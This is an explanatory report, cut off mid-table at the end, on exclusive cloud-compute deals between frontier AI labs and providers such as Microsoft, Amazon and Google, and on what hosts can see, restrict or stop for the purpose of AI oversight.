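# Exclusive Compute Deals and the Oversight of Frontier AI

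## What is a compute exclusivity arrangement, and why might it matter for oversight?

A compute exclusivity arrangement is a contract that makes one company the only, first or preferred supplier of an AI lab's computing power ("compute") or seller of access to its models. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models need a great deal of compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. A few developers, including Google, own their data centres, but most rent from a cloud provider. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the largest cloud providers, and Oracle, IBM and CoreWeave among the smaller ones.

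The best-known arrangement is between Microsoft and OpenAI. It began in June 2019 with a $1 billion investment, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), and four years later Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The companies ended that exclusivity in January 2025 but kept other exclusive terms until April 2026.

Such contracts mostly interest investors and competition lawyers, but they also matter for AI safety. A company whose machines run a model is well placed to see how people use it, refuse some uses and, as a last resort, switch it off. If every copy of a model runs on one company's machines, a regulator has only one firm to deal with. However, an attacker also has only one firm to target, and if the lab falls out with that firm, no other company is already running its model.

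### Training a model and running it

To train a model, a lab feeds very large amounts of data through thousands of chips and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until it performs well. Anyone who obtains the file of finished weights can copy it. Running the model (engineers call this inference) means loading the weights onto chips and computing an answer to each request.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that most AI compute goes to running models, known as inference. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but models produce a great many answers. The paper cited estimates that inference made up 90 percent of AWS's workload and 60 percent of the energy Google used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. Those figures are old and cover uses such as search and translation,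 so they are a poor guide to how a frontier lab now divides its chips between training and inference.

A supplier can delay or prevent the next model by withholding the compute needed to train it. Withholding the compute needed to run an existing model gives the supplier less control than it might seem. Serving millions of users takes thousands of chips, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen. Someone with the weights and modest hardware can therefore keep a model running for a small number of users after its main host has cut it off.

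### The path of a request

Suppose a firm's accounting software asks a frontier model to summarise an invoice. The software sends the text and a credential to an API, the interface through which customers' programs reach a model on someone else's machines. A gateway checks the credential and the customer's usage limits, and whoever manages the accounts can reject the request at this point. An automatic filter often inspects the text before serving software passes it to the chips that hold the weights and compute the answer piece by piece. A second filter may check the answer before it returns to the accounting software, and a meter records the usage for the bill.

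The host is whoever operates the machines on which the model runs. A different company may send the bill or run the serving software, as the documentation for the main cloud routes shows.

| Route to the model | Who bills the customer | Whose machines | Who runs the serving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's | Amazon |
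| Claude Platform on AWS | Amazon, through its marketplace | Amazon's (older accounts may run elsewhere) | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Azure option | Microsoft, through its marketplace | Microsoft's | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic option | Microsoft, through its marketplace | Infrastructure under Anthropic's control | Anthropic |

Amazon sells access to several labs' models through its Bedrock platform and controls nearly the whole path between customer and model. The weights sit in an AWS account that the model's maker cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Microsoft describes a similar separation on Azure, where the OpenAI models it hosts do not interact with OpenAI's own services. Labs still have influence through the terms on which they supply their models. AWS's *Data retention* states,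 for example, that Anthropic makes human review by AWS a condition of access to the Claude Fable models.

Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a different division of responsibilities. Amazon authenticates the caller and handles billing, while Anthropic runs the model, sets the usage limits and processes the prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two routes on which Microsoft sells access to a service that Anthropic operates, in one case on machines outside Azure. Knowing which cloud a customer buys from is therefore not enough to tell who could stop the model.

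Owning the hardware gives a company some control in every row. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses a chip can exclude others from it, crudely, by disconnecting the network or the power. A data centre's owner can do this even where another company runs all the software, although it is a blunt way to deal with one bad customer.

### Four kinds of exclusivity

Exclusive supply of compute obliges a lab to use one provider's machines. Microsoft had this position with OpenAI from 2023 to January 2025.

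When a cloud company has exclusive rights to sell API access to a lab's models, customers can't buy them from any other cloud company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported the end of Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models on 27 April 2026. A day later, Amazon announced that it would offer those models to its own customers, who it said had wanted them for years (Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity*, 2026). Exclusivity can also cover a single product. In February 2026, AWS became the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Cloud sales matter to the labs. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic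 S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

An exclusive licence gives only one company the right to use a lab's technology in its own products. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, and Microsoft (2026) announced in April that the licence would no longer be exclusive. Unlike a company with only a supply contract, a licensee that holds the weights can keep running the model after the lab has moved its own work elsewhere.

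Soft exclusivity covers terms that forbid nothing outright but pull a lab's business towards one supplier. A right of first refusal obliges the lab to offer its next contract to the existing supplier before anyone else. An equal-treatment clause stops the lab from giving a rival cloud better prices or earlier releases. OpenAI's promise to ship products first on Azure is another example, as are spending commitments. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Fortune (2026) adds that this money covers Amazon's chips as well as its cloud. If only one cloud offers a chip, a lab that has tuned its software for that chip must redo that work before it can leave.

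A company can make a very large spending commitment to a cloud provider without making it an exclusive supplier. Anthropic's stock-market filing shows minimum payments of about $276 billion to three rival clouds: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes the money even if the capacity sits idle, although each payment falls due only as the clouds deliver. Unlike a customer who rents chips by the hour, Anthropic would pay twice for the same computation if it moved work away from one of these clouds. Its own customers face no such cost, a contrast that Kahn (2026) draws in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

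### An exclusive contract and a concentrated market

A lab may depend on one company for compute because it signed a contract to do so, or because hardly any other company could supply it. These conditions often occur together and people tend to confuse them, but either can exist without the other.

| | Many capable suppliers | Few capable suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| **Exclusive contract** | A lab promises all its work to one of twenty comparable clouds (hypothetical) | OpenAI with Microsoft, 2023 to January 2025 |
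| **No exclusive contract** | A lab rents from whichever of twenty clouds is cheapest that month (hypothetical) | Anthropic in 2026, with commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |

Both real cases fall in the right-hand column, and ending an exclusive contract does not move a lab out of it. When OpenAI gained the right to sell through any cloud, it already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud, Microsoft's two largest rivals.

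Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts cloud infrastructure at 1,410, with the three largest providers holding 63 percent. Even with equal shares, those three would contribute 1,323 points, nearly all of the score. The market for frontier models scores about 1,150, based on usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

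The cloud market is only moderately concentrated by that measure. But the figure covers all cloud infrastructure, and conventional services such as storage and web hosting probably still bring in most of the revenue. A firm that rents out servers for websites is not an alternative for a lab that needs gigawatts of AI chips. The number of firms that could supply a frontier lab is therefore likely to be smaller than the index suggests, though we can't work out from the index how much smaller.

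### Why compute looks governable

The idea that governments might oversee AI through its hardware got most of its present form from a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. They compared compute with the other inputs to AI and found that data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back, while chips are physical objects. Four properties of compute follow, or nearly follow, from the fact that chips are physical.

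Large-scale compute is detectable. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the paper's example cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and a building that uses that much power is hard to hide. Compute is also excludable, since the holder of a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and measure how many operations they perform each second.

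The remaining property is a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues were writing chiefly about chipmaking, where one manufacturer produces the large majority of the most advanced chips. Cloud providers, which rent those chips out, are a different link in the chain. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes the provision of compute as significantly concentrated too, though less so than chipmaking.

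In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to cloud providers. They proposed that providers act as intermediaries between labs and regulators, much as banks help enforce money-laundering rules. Providers would secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers do and, where necessary, cut them off. They treated exclusive partnerships as a complication, and wanted the duties to apply even where the provider and the lab are the same firm or close partners, so that a lab could not escape oversight by calling its usage internal. Their scheme does not require a lab to have only one provider.

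The case has limits, and its proponents concede most of them. Finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and some dangerous specialised models never needed much. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring the content of cloud use at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. A more basic objection is that the properties of compute that would help a regulator help a private owner just as much. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that states and companies will tend to fence off for themselves any resource that is easy to meter and to deny to others.

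### Seeing, restricting and stopping

Oversight of a frontier model has three parts. Seeing means knowing who uses the model and for what. Restricting means refusing certain uses or customers while the service continues for everyone else. Stopping means ending the model's operation, for one customer or everywhere. Sastry and colleagues use slightly different categories: visibility, enforcement, and the allocation of compute among projects. Allocation is more a matter of industrial policy than of supervising a model already in use.

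The abilities to see, restrict and stop a model's use do not always belong to the same company. In Bedrock, Amazon has some ability to do all three. On the Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the prompts and sets the limits, but Amazon owns the machines and could still halt the service. The type of exclusivity also affects which abilities a company gains. An exclusive compute supplier mainly gains the ability to stop use. An exclusive seller gains the ability to see and restrict use, but only by customers who come through its own platform. An exclusive licensee may be able to keep running a model that the lab wants to withdraw.

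Whether exclusive deals concentrate control over frontier models depends on the part of oversight in question and on who runs the serving software. It is also unclear whether such concentration would be good for oversight, and whether an exclusive contract would give a regulator anything that a market with only a few hosts would not.

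## What did the contracts say, and how much exclusivity is left?

At the height of their partnership, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier, cloud seller and licensee. It has since lost exclusivity in all three roles. OpenAI now rents machines from several of Microsoft's rivals and sells through all three of the largest American clouds. Anthropic, which took money and cloud contracts from both Amazon and Google in 2023, never committed itself as fully to one company.

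Most of what the public knows about the Microsoft contract comes from joint announcements that describe each term in a sentence or two. The table shows who could do what under each version of the contract. OpenAI could also sell directly to its own customers under every version.

| Version | Who could host OpenAI's training | Which clouds could sell its models | Microsoft's licence |
|---|---|---|---|
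| 2023 | Microsoft only | Azure only | Exclusive |
| January 2025 | Other companies, if Microsoft declined the work | Azure only | Exclusive |
| October 2025 | Any company | Azure only, for API access | Exclusive, with an end tied to OpenAI's technical progress |
| February 2026 | Any company | Amazon could distribute one product, but "stateless" API calls still ran on Azure | Exclusive, on the same terms |
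| April 2026 | Any company | Any cloud, with Azure first | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |

### Exclusive supply, 2019 to 2025

Exclusive supply began before 2023, the date SiliconANGLE gives. In July 2019 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would "become our exclusive cloud provider", according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law. When Microsoft renewed the term in January 2023, it said Azure would power "all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services". Research includes training, so the exclusivity covered developing OpenAI's next model as well as running its current ones.

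Microsoft, for its part, announced in 2020 that it had built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and ranked it among the five most powerful publicly disclosed.

Microsoft's licence also protected it in case OpenAI disappeared. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told an interviewer in November 2023 that if this happened the next day, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He said Microsoft also had the people, the compute and the data.

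In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was "constrained on AI capacity", which probably helps to explain why it agreed to loosen its contract with OpenAI six months later. From January 2025 OpenAI could use other companies' data centres, but Microsoft had a right of first refusal. API access to the models stayed on Azure.

OpenAI wanted to become a conventional for-profit business, and the companies rewrote the contract again in October 2025 to allow it. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026), and OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft also ended up with a stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI, worth $135 billion, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* (2026).

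The October version kept Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI's models until both companies accepted that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. Microsoft would lose its exclusivity just when OpenAI's technology became most valuable, so the companies had opposite interests in how to interpret the definition.

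### What "stateless" meant in February 2026

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS and planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The deal also gave Amazon the exclusive right to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform.

Microsoft still had exclusive rights over API access when the Amazon deal was announced. In a joint statement that day, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that Azure "remains the exclusive cloud provider of stateless OpenAI APIs". They added that any stateless calls to OpenAI's models arising from partnerships with other companies, including Amazon, would run on Azure. OpenAI's own products, such as Frontier, would also stay there.

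The companies did not define "stateless", but engineers use the word for a service that handles each request on its own and stores nothing afterwards. Suppose the accounting software from the earlier example requests a summary of an invoice and then asks which item cost the most. With a stateless API, it has to resend the invoice and the first exchange along with the new question. A stateful service stores the conversation, and often files and unfinished work, so the software only has to send the new question. Amazon now offers a service of this kind, Bedrock Managed Agents, which was in public preview in December. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a way to build agents that "maintain context across longer tasks".

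The statement reserved only stateless calls and OpenAI's own products for Azure, which seemed to leave room for a stateful service on Amazon's machines. That is a fine distinction for a contract worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because a stateful service still has to gather what it has stored and pass it to the model at each step, and the chips do much the same work either way. The difference is mostly in how a company packages the product. Foley writes that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the Amazon deal, though it never went to court.

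The February terms also separated the seller from the host. A business that bought Frontier through Amazon would presumably have had its account with Amazon, while the product ran on Microsoft's machines. Amazon could have closed that customer's account, but only Microsoft or OpenAI could have stopped the service for everyone. Microsoft would also have earned money from the sale, because its share of OpenAI's revenue covered partnerships with other clouds.

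### What the April 2026 amendment left

The arrangement lasted two months. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI "can now serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 but would "now be non-exclusive". Microsoft kept the title of "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products would "ship first on Azure".

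The announcement doesn't define Microsoft's two remaining privileges in much detail. It doesn't specify what share of OpenAI's work a primary partner must receive, or how long a product must be on Azure before it can appear elsewhere, so "first" could mean a month earlier or an hour earlier.

The first-shipment rule applies "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Taken literally, this wording exempts OpenAI only if both conditions hold. Foley and The Next Web each paraphrase it with an "or", which makes more commercial sense and would free OpenAI whenever Microsoft was unable or unwilling to support the capabilities. The contract itself may word the exception more clearly.

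Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap. The AGI clause is gone. OpenAI's payments will continue, and Microsoft's licence will end on a fixed date, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

Microsoft's licence still matters for oversight, even though it is no longer exclusive. Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models in its own products for six more years, and other clouds can now offer them too. If OpenAI discovered a serious fault in a model and wanted to withdraw it everywhere, more companies would have to act than in 2023. The announcement does not cover whether a licensee would have to withdraw a model at OpenAI's request.

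Microsoft has the technical means to switch OpenAI off, but it also has a strong reason not to, because it depends on OpenAI for much of its future cloud revenue. Foley reports that Microsoft's backlog of cloud orders had reached $625 billion, with OpenAI responsible for 45 percent, or roughly $280 billion.

### What FTC staff found in the contracts

FTC staff saw more than the companies announced. In January 2024 the agency sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents and written answers without opening an enforcement case. The companies supplied material up to September 2024 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

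Staff published their report in January 2025, the month OpenAI's exclusive supply contract ended. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law. Because they had to protect commercial secrets, many of their findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership.

In all three partnerships, the AI developer committed to spend money with its investor. By late 2024 Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google about $2.55 billion, according to the press reports and company releases that staff collected. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting anything it agreed to when Amazon made the second half of its investment. It had also promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested.

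Staff call this circular spending because the cloud company's investment returns to it as revenue. At least one company said publicly that its investments and cloud contracts were separate, but several firms' internal documents linked them. One cloud company listed the large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

In the same files, a cloud company wrote that if its partner lab ran out of money, the company could resell the computing capacity or use it internally. When chips are scarce, then, a host can lose even a very large customer without being left with idle hardware. That makes a host's threat to stop supplying a lab more believable, at least where the host doesn't also own much of the lab.

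At least one contract let a cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought such rights might let a cloud company influence a lab, but found that their use varied. Microsoft also had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. When it gave up the seat, a spokesperson promised the press regular meetings with stakeholders and closer collaboration on "safety and security". This promise is the closest the report comes to describing oversight in the sense of supervising a model.

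Several contracts had parity clauses, which require a lab to treat its cloud partner as well as it treats someone else. One cloud company said it had asked for the same models at the same time, with the same features, prices and marketing. It also wanted salespeople to earn the same whether they sold the models on its cloud or another.

In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own API before launching it on its partner's cloud, and it could not reserve substantially better models for its direct customers.

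A clause like that could hinder a cautious release. A lab might want to start with its own API, where it can monitor how people use a new model, before offering the model on a platform such as Bedrock, where Amazon doesn't let the model's developer see the prompts. The parity clause would forbid that order. The FTC studied the clause as a competition issue, and its report contains no evidence that the clause ever stopped a lab from delaying a release for safety reasons. Still, the contract gave the cloud company some influence over release timing, which regulators did not have.

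The partnerships also let cloud companies see a lot of a lab's business. One could see its partner's API customer counts, and one saw weekly revenue trends. That data would have shown how fast the lab was growing and which lines of business to copy, but not what customers asked the model to do.

Staff warned that exclusivity terms and spending commitments could make it harder for a lab to leave its cloud partner. Their evidence predates nearly every contract now in force. OpenAI and Microsoft have amended their contract three times since September 2024, and the April 2026 announcement does not mention consultation or parity. Anthropic has signed much larger contracts with Amazon and Google, and a new one with Microsoft.

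### Anthropic's clouds, and its other suppliers

In September 2023 Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, or $800 million a year. Its current contract with Amazon averages about $11 billion a year over ten years. The press release for the 2023 deal described Amazon as Anthropic's primary cloud provider. FTC staff discuss this as brand association, meaning that the cloud company hoped the lab's reputation would attract other customers.

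Anthropic's contracts with the three big clouds are now similar but not identical. Google's runs to July 2033 and Amazon's to April 2036. Sean reports that Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract, which started in November 2026 and runs to June 2033, also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft does not deliver.

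The conditions on which a cloud company could suspend the service matter more for oversight than those on which the customer can leave, and they are harder to find. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the documents that Anthropic attached to its stock-market filing in October. The list includes financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, a lease for chips and two office leases, but no cloud hosting contract. Anthropic also blacked out prices, revenue targets and capacity figures in the documents it did attach.

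Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, but their formal influence is smaller than their investments might suggest. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that its strategic partners mostly hold a class of shares with no vote except where the law requires one. Amazon's financing agreement caps its stake at 12 percent. Any power these companies have over Anthropic comes mainly from their roles as suppliers and sellers.

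Anthropic has tried to make the suppliers interchangeable. It runs its models on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as on Nvidia's and AMD's, and manages them all "as a single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus, quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the software that assigns work to different chips and clouds took years to build. Most labs couldn't copy it quickly, so a lab whose contracts allow it to use several clouds may still be unable to do so.

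Anthropic's prospectus lists a remaining risk, which is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first because they compete with Anthropic and need chips for their own models. They could leave Anthropic short of chips without breaking an exclusive contract, or even having one.

The three clouds account for only about 31 percent of the compute and infrastructure that Anthropic has signed for. The total was $895.4 billion in early November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Broadcom leases it equipment worth $161.2 billion, and SpaceX has agreed to supply up to $120.5 billion of capacity through 2029. Anthropic also buys expensive compute at short notice. It spent about $5 billion on this in the third quarter, which helped turn the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

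Anthropic is also setting up data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the compute inside for $125.2 billion over five years. This should free it from landlords that sell rival models, though others will still be able to cut off the electricity.

It is hard to compile a full list of Anthropic's suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships, only four of which were named in both. Akamai, a cloud company to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, disclosed the deal in its filings, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. A regulator trying to find out where a frontier model runs could not rely on the lab's public documents.

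### Where the labs stand in late 2026

Within months of the April amendment, OpenAI used its new freedom to offer its models on Amazon's Bedrock platform. In October it agreed to sell them through Google Cloud as well. They will be sold there alongside Google's own Gemini models, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*. OpenAI has also opened storefronts in the AWS, Google and Oracle marketplaces this year, according to Haranas (2026) in *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'*.

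OpenAI also rents compute from Microsoft's rivals. It has used Google's cloud to run its services since a deal in the summer of 2025. Oracle is a partner in Stargate, the data-centre project that Microsoft and OpenAI cited in February as an example of compute OpenAI could buy elsewhere.

Exclusivity has therefore shrunk to a few preferences, but the largest cloud companies can now affect more labs. In 2023 Microsoft hosted OpenAI, while Amazon and Google hosted Anthropic. Today each of the three has contracts with both labs. Microsoft can no longer stop OpenAI's models by itself, but it could now disrupt part of Anthropic's service too. A regulator that wanted information about both labs' cloud customers could get much of it from any one of these companies, but no single company could provide all of it.

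The table lists the main hosts and the terms the companies have made public. Entries marked "None published" may still have undisclosed terms, because the FTC found parity clauses that no company had announced.

| Lab | Host | Spending commitment | Exclusivity or preference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion (October 2025) | "Primary" cloud partner; products ship first on Azure |
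| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion (February 2026) | Only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, under the February 2026 deal |
| OpenAI | Google | Not published | None published |
| OpenAI | Oracle, through Stargate | Not given in the Microsoft announcements | None published |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | None published |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | None published |
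| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to June 2033 | None published |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | None published |
| Google | Google | None needed | Lab and host are the same company |

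## What can a cloud provider see of a frontier model?

A cloud provider that rents chips to a lab knows who the lab is, how many chips the lab has rented and how much electricity they use, but not what the lab is computing. A provider that sells access to a finished model and also runs it handles every prompt and answer. It can store them and let its staff read them, unless it has promised its customers otherwise.

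### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues divided the oversight work of a cloud provider into four roles, with companies that rent out computing power in mind. Their definition of a compute provider excluded services that sell a ready-made model, although they thought the same roles might help there too.

As a securer, the provider protects the weights, the training data and the lab's methods from theft. This requires guards at the building, current security patches, strict separation between customers and a protected network. Large providers already have these measures. Heim and colleagues judged them good enough against opportunistic hackers, provided the lab also secures the parts it controls, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

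The provider keeps records of who rented which chips and for how long. It already needs this information to bill customers, so keeping the records takes hardly any new technology. The records are most useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators want to trace a model to the people who trained it.

A cloud provider acting as a verifier checks what customers tell it. It needs documents to confirm a customer's identity, and detecting a determined impostor requires the sort of background investigation that banks make of high-risk clients. It needs measurements from the machines to work out whether a job is training or inference and how much compute it used. Heim and colleagues thought all of this was probably feasible. The provider cannot determine finer details, such as which data went into a model, unless it reads the lab's code or data.

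As an enforcer, the provider withdraws compute from customers that break the rules. It can easily close a whole account because it controls the hardware. Stopping one model without interrupting the lab's other work is much harder, because the provider has to know which machines are running that model, and it can't find that out without looking inside the lab's jobs. A provider with little visibility into those jobs can only stop the model by cutting off other work too.

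### What the landlord sees

Heim and colleagues listed the information that hosts collect, drawing on privacy policies and on interviews with providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table condenses their list.

| Information | Does the host collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login locations | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
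| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | To some extent, probably by running more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some hosts do | To some extent, probably by running more slowly |
| Code, training data, model settings | No, by design | The host has nothing to check |

A host can infer quite a lot from the middle rows. In a frontier training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A model that serves customers constantly receives requests and returns answers, so its traffic looks different.

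Software can detect some of these patterns. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. Other researchers identified other kinds of job with similar accuracy, in some cases from power use alone. However, the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and weren't trying to hide anything, whereas a lab that wanted to avoid a reporting rule might try to disguise its jobs.

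Even with an error rate of 5 percent, most of a classifier's flags would be wrong. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs and 10 of them are frontier training runs. The classifier would flag nine or ten of those runs, along with about 50 other jobs. A flag would therefore be a reasonable basis for asking a customer about a job, but a poor one for reporting the customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers first ask customers to declare what a job is for, then use the classifier to check the answer.

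The host cannot tell from these measurements what a model is for or how it behaves. A power meter, for example, gives the same reading whether a model is learning chemistry or poetry. The host also cannot tell whether the lab ran the safety tests it says it ran.

### What encryption takes away

Cloud providers are kept from seeing their customers' code and data partly by policy. Customers can encrypt data while it is stored on a disk or sent over a network, but chips ordinarily have to decrypt it before they can compute with it. At that point, a provider with full control of the machine could in principle read it. Providers promise not to, except to maintain the cluster or comply with legal orders, and they audit their employees' access.

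Confidential computing replaces part of that promise with a technical barrier. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a trusted execution environment, an area whose contents are hidden from the machine's owner. The cloud provider would still know who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how many hours, and the power bill, but might lose some of the more detailed readings from inside each chip.

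The same hardware could also give a regulator information that no host has now. A chip can produce evidence of what ran inside the sealed area, so a lab could prove that it had run a certain safety test, or left a certain dataset out of training, without showing anyone the model. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated these methods for commercial use. The methods also depend on the lab's cooperation, and a lab that doesn't have to prove anything could use confidential computing only to hide its work from the host.

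### Estimating the size of a training run

A host can estimate the compute that went into a training run with one multiplication:

**training compute = chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × utilisation**

An operation is a single calculation, usually an addition or a multiplication. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the job achieves.

Take a run on 40,000 chips that lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that:

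40,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This puts the run just over 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that the government has since revoked.

The host knows the number of chips and the hours from its own invoice, and the chipmaker publishes the chips' top speed. Utilisation, or how busy the chips were, is harder to determine. At 100 percent utilisation, the example comes to 3.1 × 10^26 operations, but below about 32 percent it doesn't reach the threshold. A host with only billing records therefore can't tell whether the run reached the threshold, and would have to guess unless it also had utilisation readings.

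The number of chips needed also depends on the assumed speed of each chip. Heim and colleagues estimated that a lab would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. If each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation, so they must have assumed a slower chip or left a wide margin.

If the lab divides the same run equally between two clouds, each host records about 6 × 10^25 operations, and neither record shows that the run passed 10^26.

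| Number of equal hosts | Each host's estimate at 40% utilisation | Each host's upper limit at 100% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |

With two hosts, a cautious provider would still have reason to ask questions, because the chips it rented out could have passed the threshold at full speed. With four, they would have stayed below it even at full speed.

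Heim and colleagues wrote that large training runs needed chips in the same place, which makes it hard to train half a model in each of two clouds at the same time. It would be easier to train for 45 days with one provider, then copy the weights and continue with another. Each host's total would again be about 6 × 10^25 operations, but each would see all 40,000 chips at work, which is why Heim and colleagues want hosts to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total. Hosts also meter the data that leaves their clusters, which could help to show that machines elsewhere took part. To catch the remaining cases, providers would have to report in a standard format and share enough information for someone to add up the figures.

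A lab can split its work across providers without meaning to hide anything, as Anthropic does with its pool of rented chips. OpenAI lists at least five companies that provide infrastructure for its API, including CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras. Each host knows only its own share of the work, but the lab knows the total, so a regulator would probably start by asking the lab and then check the answer against the hosts' records.

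That check is simpler with an exclusive host because there is only one set of records. But the host's total covers the lab's experiments and its service to customers as well as the training run, so it gives only an upper limit for any one model. The host still has to work out which chips were used for what.

### Who reads the prompts

Once a model is in use, a cloud provider can learn little from the amount of compute about how people are using it. Learning more requires examining the prompts and answers, and which company does this depends on the sales channel. The table shows the usual arrangements in late 2026, excluding any exemptions customers have negotiated.

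| Channel | Who monitors use | What the monitor keeps | What the lab sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI | Logs that may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | The logs |
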